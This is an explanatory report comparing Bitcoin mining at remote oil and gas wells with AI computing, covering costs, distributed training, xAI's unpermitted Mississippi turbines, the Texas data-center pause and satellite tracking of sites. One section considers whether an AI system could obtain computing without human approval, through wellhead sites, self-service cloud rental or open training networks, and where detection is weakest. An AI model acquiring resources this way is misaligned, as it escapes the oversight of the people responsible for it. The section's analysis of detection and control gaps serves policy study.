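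Applications are the earliest sign of a new mine, but many are for projects that nobody will build. In late 2023, Texas's grid operator had requests for 41 GW of new mining, four times the capacity of all the mines EIA could measure nationwide. Two years later, it had about 20 GW of mining requests. Applications can also be wrong about ownership, as Mojek's was in Alberta.

A survey can produce the most detail, but only about companies that officials have already found. EIA designed its 2024 form for "identified" mining companies, according to its *Supporting Statement*, so a private company that had avoided publicity would not have received one. Company filings have a similar gap because they cover publicly traded companies like Riot, but not someone like Ed Ingve with a few dozen machines beside an oil well.

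Clear satellite images can show trailers, engines and cooling fans without the operator's cooperation, but they can't show who owns the equipment, and a container of mining machines may look much like a container of AI chips. A wellhead mine can also arrive and leave between two pictures, whereas a large AI campus takes many months to build and then stays in place, which gives analysts time to find it.

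Tips can reveal a site that appears in no official record, but the people who send them often know little more than what they can hear. In Brazeau County, for example, the residents who complained about noise from a generator didn't know that it powered a mine.

Ownership is the hardest fact to establish from outside, and for some purposes it matters most. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Senate Intelligence Committee wants intelligence agencies to help law enforcement shut down mines that threaten national security. The agencies could not identify those mines from a power reading or a photograph. If a private company runs an off-grid mine far from any neighbors, the owner's name might appear only in a land lease, a gas contract or a permit application, and the operator may never have applied for a permit.

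## Can AI computing move to remote energy as Bitcoin mining did?

Some AI computing can move to remote energy, but less freely than Bitcoin mining did. A few megawatts at an oil well can power chips that answer users' questions or run jobs with no deadline, and Crusoe was running AI chips at a remote site in Montana by 2022. Training the largest models takes hundreds of times more gas than such a site has. AI companies also have less reason than miners to look for cheap gas, because they earn about 50 times as much from the same electricity.

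### How mining compares with AI work

AI computing has two main forms, training and inference. Training builds a model by repeatedly adjusting its billions of internal numbers, called parameters. Inference uses the finished model to answer requests. Both mostly run on GPUs, chips originally designed for graphics.

| | Bitcoin mining | AI inference | Training a large AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data link | 25 megabits per second is enough for a site | Modest for text, more for video | Tens of gigabytes per second between servers |
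| Effect of a power cut | Lost income but no lost work | Users wait, or another site takes over | Usually stops the whole run |
| Smallest useful site | One machine | One server, for many models | Over 100 MW for the largest models |
| Revenue per megawatt-hour | About $54 (November 2026) | About $2,700 (2026 estimate) | About the same, if the chips are rented out |
| Cost of machines per megawatt | About $3.3 million new in 2022, far less used | At least $10 million in 2023 | The same, plus a faster network |
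| Cooling | Fans, sometimes outdoors | Air or liquid | Mostly liquid |
| Staff | About one person per 2 MW at the mines Crusoe sold | Probably more | Probably more |
| Resale of chips | Only to other miners | To anyone who runs AI, graphics or scientific work | The same |

Training differs from the other two in how much data its chips exchange. In an ordinary training run, each group of chips processes part of the data, works out how the parameters should change, and exchanges these corrections with the other groups before any of them starts the next step. *Agora* (2026), a paper on training over the internet, puts typical link speeds at hundreds of gigabytes per second inside a server and tens between servers.

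If a model has 72 billion parameters and each correction takes two bytes, a full set of corrections is 144 gigabytes. One link at ten gigabytes per second could send it in 14 seconds, and a real cluster uses many links at once. The satellite link that Crusoe offered its well sites would take nearly 13 hours to send the corrections for each step.

Inference needs much less bandwidth. Sending a finished model of that size to a well would also take 13 hours, but it would only have to be done once. A 1,000-word answer is about six kilobytes, so the satellite link could carry around 500 of them a second. The link would delay each reply by more than a second, which is annoying in a conversation but doesn't matter for summarizing a batch of documents overnight.

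Power cuts matter more when a computing site has customers. In its *ESG Report 2022* (2023), Crusoe explained that mining had let it test an unreliable gas supply without worrying about how power cuts would affect customers. But its AI cloud service came with uptime commitments. A power cut during AI training also erases any progress made since the model was last saved.

AI hardware is also harder to house than mining hardware. *Crypto mines are turning into AI factories* (Smolaks, 2025) reports that most mines have no spare power or cooling equipment, and many have no batteries or backup generators. Miners generally treat their machines as disposable. Applied Digital, a mining company building an AI campus in North Dakota, planned two utility feeds, spare cooling equipment and 360,000 gallons of chilled water to protect its chips during a power cut.

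A rack of current Nvidia chips draws 130 kilowatts or more, and Smolaks expects racks of over 500 kilowatts by the end of 2027. Such racks need liquid cooling, which is possible at an oil well. Crusoe installed its first liquid-cooled oil-field system in Texas in 2024 to cope with hotter weather.

The machine costs in the table are rough. A top mining machine cost about $10,000 in 2022 and drew about 3 kilowatts. DCD's *Crusoe pivots to building data centers* reports that Crusoe borrowed $200 million in 2023 to buy 20,000 GPUs. It also reports that Crusoe's design for a 100,000-GPU building needed 103 MW, or about 1 kilowatt per GPU. Together, these figures give $10 million per megawatt, which is probably too low because the loan may not have covered the full price.

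The staffing figure comes from the 135 or so people who moved to NYDIG with the mines. AI sites probably need more staff because they have more complicated cooling and networks to maintain.

GPUs should be easier to resell than mining machines. Old mining machines find buyers, as Ed Ingve's 34 used ASICs show, but those buyers are other miners, who have the least money when the price of bitcoin falls. Segal, Anderson and Aggarawal (2025), in *Crusoe*, note that a GPU's owner can switch it between training and inference.

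### Free gas is worth little to an AI company

Electricity was the miners' main running cost, but it matters much less for an AI data center. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) model the finances of a new 100 MW AI data center, which earns nearly $200 million a month at full capacity, or about $2,700 per megawatt-hour.

In one model, doubling the price of electricity costs an American data center $441 million over its life, out of a total value of roughly $10 billion. Free electricity would presumably be worth about the same amount, just over 4% of the total. Opening a year late costs more, at $543 million.

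Outages at a well could cost an AI site more than the free gas saves. At the efficiency assumed earlier, generating a megawatt-hour takes about 10 Mcf of gas, so compared with buying gas at $2 per Mcf, free gas would save the site about $170,000 per megawatt each year. Crusoe's oil-field systems were available 97.7% of the time, so a site with no backup would be down for about 200 hours a year. An AI site earning $2,700 per megawatt-hour would lose about $550,000 of revenue per megawatt in that time, compared with about $11,000 for a miner.

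These results depend on what customers pay to rent AI chips. Phillips-Robins and colleagues call their conclusions tentative, and their revenue figure assumes current prices. If rental prices fell sharply, energy would take up a larger share of the budget. Energy costs would matter most for old chips that cost little to buy and earn little, just as free gas made Ingve's old ASICs worth running.

For now, the better argument for remote gas is speed. A company that would otherwise wait years for a grid connection could afford to pay double for power if that let it open a data center a year sooner. But this works only if the wells have enough gas to power it.

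### The gas for a one-gigawatt campus

A campus that draws 1 GW uses 24 million kilowatt-hours a day. To supply it, generators that need 10,000 Btu per kilowatt-hour would burn 240 billion Btu of fuel a day, or about 240,000 Mcf of gas. That is 800 times the 300 Mcf a day that one Crusoe module needs.

Data from two companies provide a check on this figure. In January 2026, Radiant Ridge Energy signed a letter of intent for a 40 MW plant in northern Alberta that would use 9 to 10 million cubic feet of gas a day, according to ADI Analytics' *Stranded gas in Alberta and the Permian move data centers*. At that rate, 1 GW would take 225,000 to 250,000 Mcf a day. Crusoe's *Impact Report 2024* lists 10.4 billion cubic feet of gas and 1.3 TWh of electricity for the year. At that ratio, the campus would need only about 190,000 Mcf a day. Oil-field gas often holds more heat per cubic foot than the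 standard figure, which probably explains the difference.

Most oil companies produce far less gas than even the lower amount. Hart Energy reported that XCL Resources, the Utah company that worked with Crusoe, produced 40 to 50 million cubic feet a day from all its wells. A 1 GW campus would need about five times as much. In 2024, Crusoe had equipment at 43 oil-field locations, which generated an average of only 3.5 MW each.

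A developer could in principle connect hundreds of wells to one campus, but that would take pipes, compressors and a processing plant. The gas was cheap because the wells lacked this equipment. Once it is built, the owner may be able to sell the gas to other buyers at a normal price.

The campus would also outlast many of the wells. Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume a data center life of 12 years, and shale wells decline much faster than that. Somebody would have to keep drilling to supply the campus with gas, whereas Crusoe could move its mining trailers.

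A whole gas region, however, could supply a large AI campus. The Texas Tribune's *West Texas wants to sell its natural gas to AI data centers* (2025) reports that the region's pipelines can carry 6.5 billion cubic feet a day. A 1 GW campus would use less than 4% of that. Oil companies there were paying others to take their gas earlier in the year, so they would welcome a large customer nearby.

Chevron, the second-largest producer in the Permian Basin, wants to build data centers near its gas production. Fortune's *How Chevron became the AI darling of Big Oil* (2026) reports that Chevron's talks with big cloud companies turned to gas about two years earlier, when the cloud companies realized the grid could not supply enough power. West Texas has plenty of land and gas, and little demand for electricity.

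Producers want to sell gas near the well under long-term agreements, according to the law firm Bracewell (2026). A data center campus could buy gas this way without relying on raw gas from a few wells. Relying on raw gas is difficult, according to PB Oil and Gas Magazine, because the supply is uneven and untreated gas can contain impurities such as nitrogen, which lowers its heat content. DiChristopher and Staines (2026) describe the growth of on-site power at data centers as an opportunity for pipeline companies.

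AI data centers can therefore be built in the same gas-producing regions as Bitcoin mines without using the same gas. Miners used leftover gas that pipelines did not carry away, but a large AI campus needs a connection to an existing pipeline or a gas field big enough to justify building a new one.

### The AI chips at Crusoe's oil fields

Of Bitcoin mining's practices, using small sites carries over best to AI computing, and Crusoe tried it early. In November 2021, the company began offering data center space in 250-kilowatt modules in the oil fields of North Dakota and Montana (Crusoe, 2021). The modules had two power feeds, battery backup and redundant cooling. Fiber-optic lines with a microwave backup replaced the satellite link and offered speeds from 1 to several hundred gigabits per second.

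In 2022, Crusoe launched its AI cloud with a small cluster of Nvidia A100 chips in a container in Montana, Segal and colleagues report. Demand soon exceeded supply, and the company expanded to larger buildings in Texas and Virginia. Cavness told Hart Energy that Crusoe could put AI computing, mining or both on a well pad, though the two needed different data center designs.

DCD's *MCFI to build modular data center for flare gas mitigation* describes another project from this period, a 500-kilowatt unit ordered for a North Dakota oil well. It was to have 20 racks of Nvidia servers, liquid cooling and battery backup. The manufacturer did not name its customer, but the design closely matched what Crusoe was selling. It is unclear whether the unit ever ran at the well.

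Flared gas supplied about a third of Crusoe Cloud's energy in 2023, and the rest came from other companies' data centers, according to Crusoe's *Impact Report 2023* (2024). Crusoe didn't give the amount in megawatts, but its other figures imply that flared gas supplied at most about 26 MW on average. All its grid-connected and third-party sites, including those used for mining, consumed about 460 gigawatt-hours. Even if the cloud had used all of that, flared gas would have supplied only half as much, or 230 gigawatt-hours. The real figure must have been much lower, because the 20,000 GPUs that Crusoe was buying that year would have needed only about 20 MW in total.

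The AI company Together used Crusoe's cloud to train the model behind OpenChatKit, a set of tools for building chatbots, and a start-up called Jua used it to train a weather model. Crusoe didn't say whether either job ran at an oil field, so these examples are weak evidence that anyone trained a model on flared gas.

By 2024, Crusoe had flared gas, sites and AI customers, but most of its GPUs were in Iceland, in data centers that use geothermal and hydroelectric power. Flared gas still supplied 87% of the company's electricity that year, so the great majority of that gas power must have gone to mining. Cavness told DCD that the company's new AI facilities increasingly looked like "large, permanent building structures" instead of modules.

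Iceland is also a remote source of energy, but it suits AI much better than a well does. Its power is steady, its climate helps with cooling, and Crusoe could rent space in existing buildings.

### Wellhead projects in 2025 and 2026

The newer projects are mostly plans. COMPRESSORtech2's *Radiant Ridge, Nordcon partner to convert natural gas into computing power* describes a 3 MW data center at well sites in Western Canada. The companies say it will do "high-performance computing", which usually includes AI but can include many other kinds of work. Radiant Ridge's 40 MW project is at an even earlier stage, with a letter of intent that doesn't commit anyone to build it.

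Canaan has launched a pilot near Calgary that ADI Analytics calls "gas-to-compute". Canaan is best known for making Bitcoin mining machines, so the pilot may well be mining Bitcoin. None of these projects is good evidence that AI is running at gas wells as of 2026.

A single gas well could still support practical AI computing. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI's campus at Abilene was running about 100,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips on just over 200 MW in December 2025. At that rate of about 2 kW per chip, the 1.25 MW from a 300 Mcf well could run about 600 chips, more than enough to serve a large model to many users. If they earned as much as chips in an ordinary data center, they would bring in nearly $2.5 million a month, compared with about $48,000 from Bitcoin mining.

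But an operator who already has 600 such chips can put them almost anywhere with 1.25 MW of spare power. Segal and colleagues describe how Crusoe can shift work to another site when one loses power, but this solves the reliability problem only if the other site has spare chips. Keeping AI chips idle as backup costs more than keeping mining machines idle.

### Training across distant sites

If one gas well can't power enough chips to train a large model, perhaps chips at many wells could train it together. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) cites Google and OpenAI models that were trained on chips in several data centers. Those data centers are large, however, and linking hundreds of small ones is harder.

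One solution is for each site to train its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites exchange and combine their changes. Exchanging changes every 100 steps instead of every step cuts the traffic by 99%. The copies diverge between exchanges, so waiting too long can make the combined model worse. With the slowest fiber link that Crusoe offered at its oil fields, sending the 144 gigabytes from the earlier example would take 19 minutes, which is acceptable if the site then trains for several hours.

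Outages are a separate problem. If 800 modules each had the 97.7% availability of Crusoe's systems and failed independently, about 18 of them would be down at any moment. The chance of all 800 running at once would be less than one in 100 million, so a method that makes every site wait for all the others would almost never complete a step.

Decoupled DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind (2026), reduces this waiting by fitting the communication between sites into longer periods of computing, so one part of the system doesn't block another. In Google's test, it trained a model more than 20 times faster than conventional methods, without any new custom network between the facilities. Google says the method can turn "stranded resources into useful capacity", by which it means unused chips, not unused energy.

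Groups without their own data centers have made progress as well. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model that participants trained over ordinary internet connections. Anyone could join without approval. The model did about as well on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning as some centrally trained models of similar size, though the training data and methods differed. Those models, such as Meta's LLaMA, were no longer close to the best available in 2026.

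Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* estimates that the computing power used in such projects is growing about 20-fold a year. It concludes that training a leading model this way is technically feasible, but that these groups are unlikely to gather enough computing power to do it this decade. The main obstacle is now the number of chips rather than the connections between them.

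The same applies to wells. Eight hundred modules would hold about half a million of the newest chips. A company that could afford that many chips would have little reason to spread them over 800 sites, each with its own engine to repair. Distributed training makes more sense for a company with several large campuses, or for people who already own chips in different places.

### Could an AI system obtain a remote site by itself?

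It would be hard to run an AI system without anyone's approval, even at a well with no utility account, because setting up such a site takes a lot of people. Somebody has to agree to the use of the land, sell the gas, supply the chips, install the engine and keep repairing it.

Even Link Global's unapproved plant at Greystone Manor depended on one company for gas and another for computers. An AI system at a well would depend on similar partners for as long as it stayed there, and any of them could cut it off.

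Chips are a bigger obstacle for AI than they were for Bitcoin miners. Ingve could start with cheap used ASICs, but those can't run AI. Six hundred GPUs would cost at least $6 million even at the price implied by Crusoe's 2023 loan. An AI system would need that money and a supplier willing to deliver the chips to an oil field.

It would be very hard for an AI system to build a site without people's help, but those people could help without giving informed approval, and they can't be relied on to notice who or what is using the site. A landowner or mechanic at an AI site might know as little about what the computers were doing as the Brazeau County residents knew about the mine near them.

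Renting computing capacity would be far easier than building it. Crusoe Cloud has offered self-service sign-up since its general launch in 2023, and customers don't need to know where the chips are or deal with the gas supplier. If an AI system ever obtained computing without approval, the company renting out the chips would therefore be much more likely to notice than an oil regulator would.

Open training networks such as the one behind *Covenant-72B* have no single company in that position. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* describes community projects of this kind as having no central point of control. Participants pool chips for a shared project, but no single participant gets free use of them. Epoch AI is concerned about regulating the people who run such projects. It says governments can regulate AI training fairly easily while only a few large companies can afford it, but would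 have trouble keeping up if thousands of scattered computers could do the same work.

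## Have AI data centers with their own gas power also run ahead of regulators?

At least one AI company has run gas turbines without air permits. xAI, which belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceX and now calls itself SpaceXAI, used dozens of them to power its data centers around Memphis, Tennessee. Alberta's regulator found most of the province's unapproved Bitcoin mines only when neighbors complained about the noise. Mississippi's regulator, by contrast, knew about xAI's largest power plant before the turbines arrived and told the company it didn't need an air permit. A federal judge has since rejected the regulator's reasoning.

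The Texas governor's August 2026 pause on new grid connections for data centers did not cover sites that generate their own power. Officials can spot a large AI site far more easily than a bitcoin miner's trailer at an oil well, but they may have no rule that covers it, or may decide not to apply the one they have.

### xAI's turbines in Memphis and Southaven

xAI started building in Memphis in 2024. At its first data center there, Colossus 1, it ran as many as 35 turbines that the NAACP, a civil rights organization, said had no permits. It then removed 20 and obtained permits for the other 15, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit*.

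xAI built the power plant for its second Memphis data center, Colossus 2, about a mile away in Southaven, across the state line in Mississippi. The research institute Epoch AI called this an unusual choice and suggested that xAI may have wanted faster approval, as 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports.

The choice let xAI install turbines quickly. In July 2025 the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality (MDEQ) wrote that it understood the turbines would be "mobile" and "temporary" because each would stay on a flatbed trailer. On that reading they needed no air permit. The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* summarizes the NAACP's account that xAI installed turbines between August 1 and December 18, 2025, and had at least 27 on site by April 2026, with a combined capacity of at least 495 MW. That is about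 twice the capacity of all the mining trailers Crusoe said it had deployed at oil fields. Crusoe's generators were also portable, but the company held an air permit for its engines at the Altuve Pad in Montana.

xAI had a strong reason not to wait for permanent turbines. In the financial model described earlier, opening a 100 MW data center a year late costs $543 million. At the same rate, a year's delay to 495 MW would cost about $2.7 billion.

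### The NAACP's lawsuit

The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had contradicted Mississippi's reading in January 2026, according to Truthout's *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit*. But the turbines kept running, and on April 14 the NAACP sued xAI under the Clean Air Act, asking the court to stop the company from running them unless they went through the state's permitting process.

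The NAACP estimated that the first 27 turbines could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, which contribute to smog. If the estimate is for full power all year, it equals about 0.36 kilograms per megawatt-hour, roughly half the rated emissions of Link Global's generators at Kirkwall in Alberta. The Southaven plant was therefore fairly clean per unit of power, but it was about 140 times the size of Kirkwall and had homes, schools and churches nearby. The NAACP's estimate rose to more than 5,000 tons as xAI added turbines.

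In June the Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. It argued that only the federal government could enforce the Clean Air Act, so it could end the lawsuit, and that the data center mattered to national security because the Pentagon uses xAI's models. It also said that permitting was Mississippi's job and relied on the state's decision that no permit was necessary, although the EPA had said five months earlier that turbines like these were not exempt.

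Judge Debra Brown let the Justice Department join the NAACP's lawsuit against xAI but refused on October 19 to dismiss it. She wrote that Congress meant to let private citizens bring such cases when governments choose not to act, according to Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026).

On October 30, Judge Brown rejected xAI's motion, which argued that the turbines were mobile, that the NAACP had no standing to sue, and that such private lawsuits were unconstitutional. She held that the exemption for mobile equipment could not cover machines of that size that weren't "self-propelled or intended to be propelled" while running, according to La Nación's *SpaceXAI started Southaven data center construction without water permits, Mississippi alleges*.

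The rulings let the case go ahead without deciding whether xAI broke the law, although the second one removes the company's main defense unless a higher court disagrees. Neither ruling has stopped the turbines. When Brown issued the second one, she hadn't yet ruled on the NAACP's request for an injunction, and MDEQ says her order doesn't bind the agency because it isn't a party to the case.

### How temporary the turbines were

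MDEQ's exemption lets turbines on trailers run for up to 12 months. The first ones at Southaven would have reached that limit around August 1, 2026. On July 30, xAI announced an agreement with MDEQ on a fixed timeline for removing its temporary turbines, which by then numbered 69 (Broadband Breakfast, *SpaceX Removing Gas Turbines from Mississippi Data Center*, 2026). xAI said that removing them all would take a year (Campbell, *SpaceXAI says it will take a year*, 2026). MDEQ has also let some of them run for five extra months because the permanent turbines are late. If the removal does take a year, xAI will have relied on temporary turbines at Southaven for nearly two years.

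The replacement plant has 41 permanent turbines, which do have an air permit. *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven* (Ireland, 2026) reports that Mississippi's permit board upheld that permit after a hearing on November 9 and 10. The Daily Memphian's *Mississippi regulator affirms SpaceXAI turbine permits* fairly describes this as the state ruling in favor of itself, but opponents at least had a chance to question the plant. The Greystone Manor residents in Alberta had no such chance before Link Global started its generators.

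### Thirty acres of construction

xAI also started building at Southaven without the permits that keep dirt and chemicals from washing off construction sites. Here MDEQ had granted no exemption. It learned of the work at a meeting in July 2026, when "it became apparent" that the company had already started on about 30 acres for which it was still seeking permits. Inspectors went the next day and confirmed it. At one property, construction seemed to have begun around the start of the year, although the last stormwater permit there had expired in 2023.

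For about six months, MDEQ apparently missed a large building project by a company it was already dealing with over turbines. The site was in plain view, and recent satellite images would have shown the work. MDEQ either had no routine for checking activity on the ground against its list of permits or had a slow one.

xAI told investors that the penalties could reach $6.1 million. At the maximum of $25,000 a day, that would cover 244 days of violations, added up across its sites. It would be huge by local standards: TechRadar's *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI hit with multi-million dollar fine* mentions earlier fines in Mississippi of $4,200 and $10,200 for similar offenses. But a data center using 495 MW would earn about $32 million a day at the rental prices used earlier, so $6.1 million is less than five hours' revenue. Penalties in the NAACP's case, if it wins, would come on top of that.

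### Abilene and the Chevron plant

Crusoe's campus in Abilene, Texas, also has a gas plant, but it is connected to the grid, so it has to deal with two authorities. The Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ) issues permits for emissions from power plants. Large new customers need approval from the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid. The EIA's annual census of power plants also covers the gas plant because of the grid connection.

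Chevron has signed a 20-year agreement to supply Microsoft with 2.67 GW of gas-fired power in Reeves County, West Texas, starting in 2028, according to UA.News' *SpaceX likely received first permit for a data center in Texas*. The planned plant will run off-grid, so ERCOT doesn't have to approve it. Under the EIA's current instructions, Chevron would not have to report it in the census either, although the plant would be more than ten times the size of Crusoe's whole oil-field fleet.

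### The Texas pause

On August 3, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott told ERCOT and the state's utility commission to audit data centers before connecting any more of them. The queue held more than 1,800 projects with a combined demand of 474 GW, over five times the grid's record peak. WTOP News' *Data center approvals in Texas halted until audits completed* (2026) notes that no state or federal database of data centers existed, though Texas Tribune reporters had identified at least 335 operating in the state. Jacobs reports in *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects* that the utility commission had surveyed 377 data center companies about their power and water use, and 28 replied.

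Abbott's audit was more demanding. Developers had to disclose their water use, tax breaks, noise and ownership, and whether they planned to generate their own electricity, according to FOX 26 Houston's *Gov. Abbott orders pause for all data centers*. But the audit covered only projects seeking a grid connection. *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026), a KUT story carried by KERA News, notes that the pause left out data centers with their own power plants, such as the Chevron project. Sites of 25 to 75 MW only had to complete a survey, and El Paso was exempt because it lies outside ERCOT's territory.

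The excluded group was large. Jagran's *नई गवर्नर के सख्त नियमों से पहले SpaceX का बड़ा कदम* cites the research company Cleanview, which counted 59 American data centers that plan to generate their own power. They total 90 GW, about half of it in Texas. ERCOT had given provisional approval to 66.4 GW of projects by September. Some of the self-powered projects may also want a grid connection. Developers will probably never build many of them, or many of the projects in ERCOT's queue.

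Texas has a sensible reason to treat grid-connected and off-grid sites differently. Senate Bill 6, a 2025 Texas law, requires companies that want a large grid connection to prove that they control the site, pay most of the cost of grid upgrades, and agree to disconnect in an emergency. Those duties would serve no purpose at an off-grid site, which needs no upgrades and can't cause a blackout. But an off-grid site still uses water, makes noise and pollutes the air, and Abbott wanted to know about the water and noise.

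In September he extended the pause to environmental permits, which affected self-powered sites by different means. The dates below come from The National Law Review's *Texas Pauses All Environmental Permitting for Data Centers* and, for November, UA.News.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Effect on an off-grid site |
|---|---|---|
| June 10 | Abbott tells regulators to make data centers pay for their electric infrastructure | Little or none |
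| August 3 | Abbott pauses new grid connections until an audit | None |
| September 21 | Abbott tells TCEQ to stop issuing permits for data center projects | Holds up the air permit for its gas plant |
| November 16 | TCEQ returns to normal reviews | Can get its air permit again |

Off-grid developers now had to wait for an audit that did not include their projects. Abbott also said that after the audit, TCEQ should approve only audited data centers that followed his directives, which left it unclear how an off-grid data center could qualify.

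It is also unclear how much the September order stopped. The campaign groups FracTracker and Public Citizen counted 35 permitting actions in the weeks after it (Baddour 2026, *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds*). TCEQ said it was complying (Foxhall 2026, *Watchdog group criticizes TCEQ for advancing data center permits*), and the governor's spokesman said the state had approved no permits. Both sides could be right if most of the 35 actions were steps towards a permit, since Abbott had told TCEQ only to stop issuing permits.

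Weber (2026), in *Why is Texas Gov. Greg Abbott pausing permits*, reports that Beth Garza, who used to monitor the state's grid operators, doubted that Abbott could impose his requirements without a new law. Texas's agriculture commissioner, Sid Miller, called the August order "all hat and no cattle" and wanted "laws with teeth". The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, hoped a quick audit would separate responsible developers from the rest. President Trump called the pause a mistake.

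TCEQ resumed its reviews once ERCOT had collected the developers' answers, more than three weeks before ERCOT was due to publish its conclusions. Jagran reports that TCEQ then issued three air permits, all for power plants: one for SpaceX's planned $24 billion computing complex at Boca Chica, one to supply a data center near San Marcos, and one for Atlas Energy Solutions northeast of Abilene. The first projects to benefit were therefore power plants, which the August order had left out.

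Texas may adopt stricter rules. Gina Hinojosa, who won the November election for governor, campaigned on halting new data centers and giving local people more say over where they are built. John Carrington, the head of ERock, says Arkansas, Oklahoma and West Virginia are ready to take projects that Texas discourages. He has a financial interest in such projects because ERock supplies their generators, but a company that doesn't need a particular grid can move more easily than one that does.

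### How Epoch AI measures a data center from above

With no official database, one of the best public sources on large AI sites is Epoch AI's map. 404 Media describes how Epoch's researchers estimate a site's power:

1. They find the site through news, rumors, existing databases and public documents such as building permits.
2. They look for cooling equipment in satellite images. An AI data center gives off so much heat that the cooling units have to stand on the roof or beside the building.
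3. They identify the type of cooling, count the units and fans, and measure the fans' diameter and the space each unit takes up.
4. A model turns these measurements into an estimate of power, which they compare with turbine permits, land-use records and company statements. From the power they estimate the number of chips and the cost.

The cooling model alone can be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, because a picture doesn't show how fast the fans turn. Abilene gives a rough idea of the uncertainty. Oracle, which leases the campus, told investors that six of its eight buildings were complete by September 10, 2026, and Epoch's estimate for those six was 618 MW. If the eight buildings share the planned 1.2 GW equally, six should have about 900 MW. Either the six were not yet fully equipped, or the estimate was low.

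Turbines can help in estimating how many chips a data center is running, but they don't measure it directly. Epoch's researchers thought that 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips were running at Colossus 2, based partly on turbines that looked connected and partly on Musk's posts. At about 2 kilowatts each, those chips would need about 220 MW, less than half of what the NAACP says the turbines could supply by April 2026. The rest could be spare capacity, or power for chips that xAI had yet to install.

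As of November 2025, Epoch's map covered an estimated 15% of the AI computing power that chip makers had delivered worldwide. Epoch says that it may miss obscure sites, and that the many data centers below 100 MW could together be significant. The computers at a typical gas well would use only about 1.25 MW. A site like Chevron's, by contrast, would burn hundreds of millions of cubic feet of gas a day and need large pipelines to deliver it, so its owner could not hide it even without satellite imagery.

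Pictures taken from above can't show who uses the chips. In May 2026 xAI agreed to give Anthropic, a rival AI company, access to 300 MW of computing at Colossus 1, and the site would have looked the same before and after the deal.

Even a large site is harder to track when it is exempt from permits, because permits are one of Epoch's sources. An application for turbines normally gives their number and size before they arrive. xAI needed no air permit for its temporary turbines, so outsiders had to count them. In July 2026, Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* gave the number as 59, while xAI said it was 69.

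A correct count of the turbines would not have settled whether they needed permits. MDEQ, the EPA and Judge Brown all knew the turbines were large machines on trailers, but MDEQ disagreed with the other two. The dispute reached a court because the NAACP had members nearby and lawyers willing to take the case.
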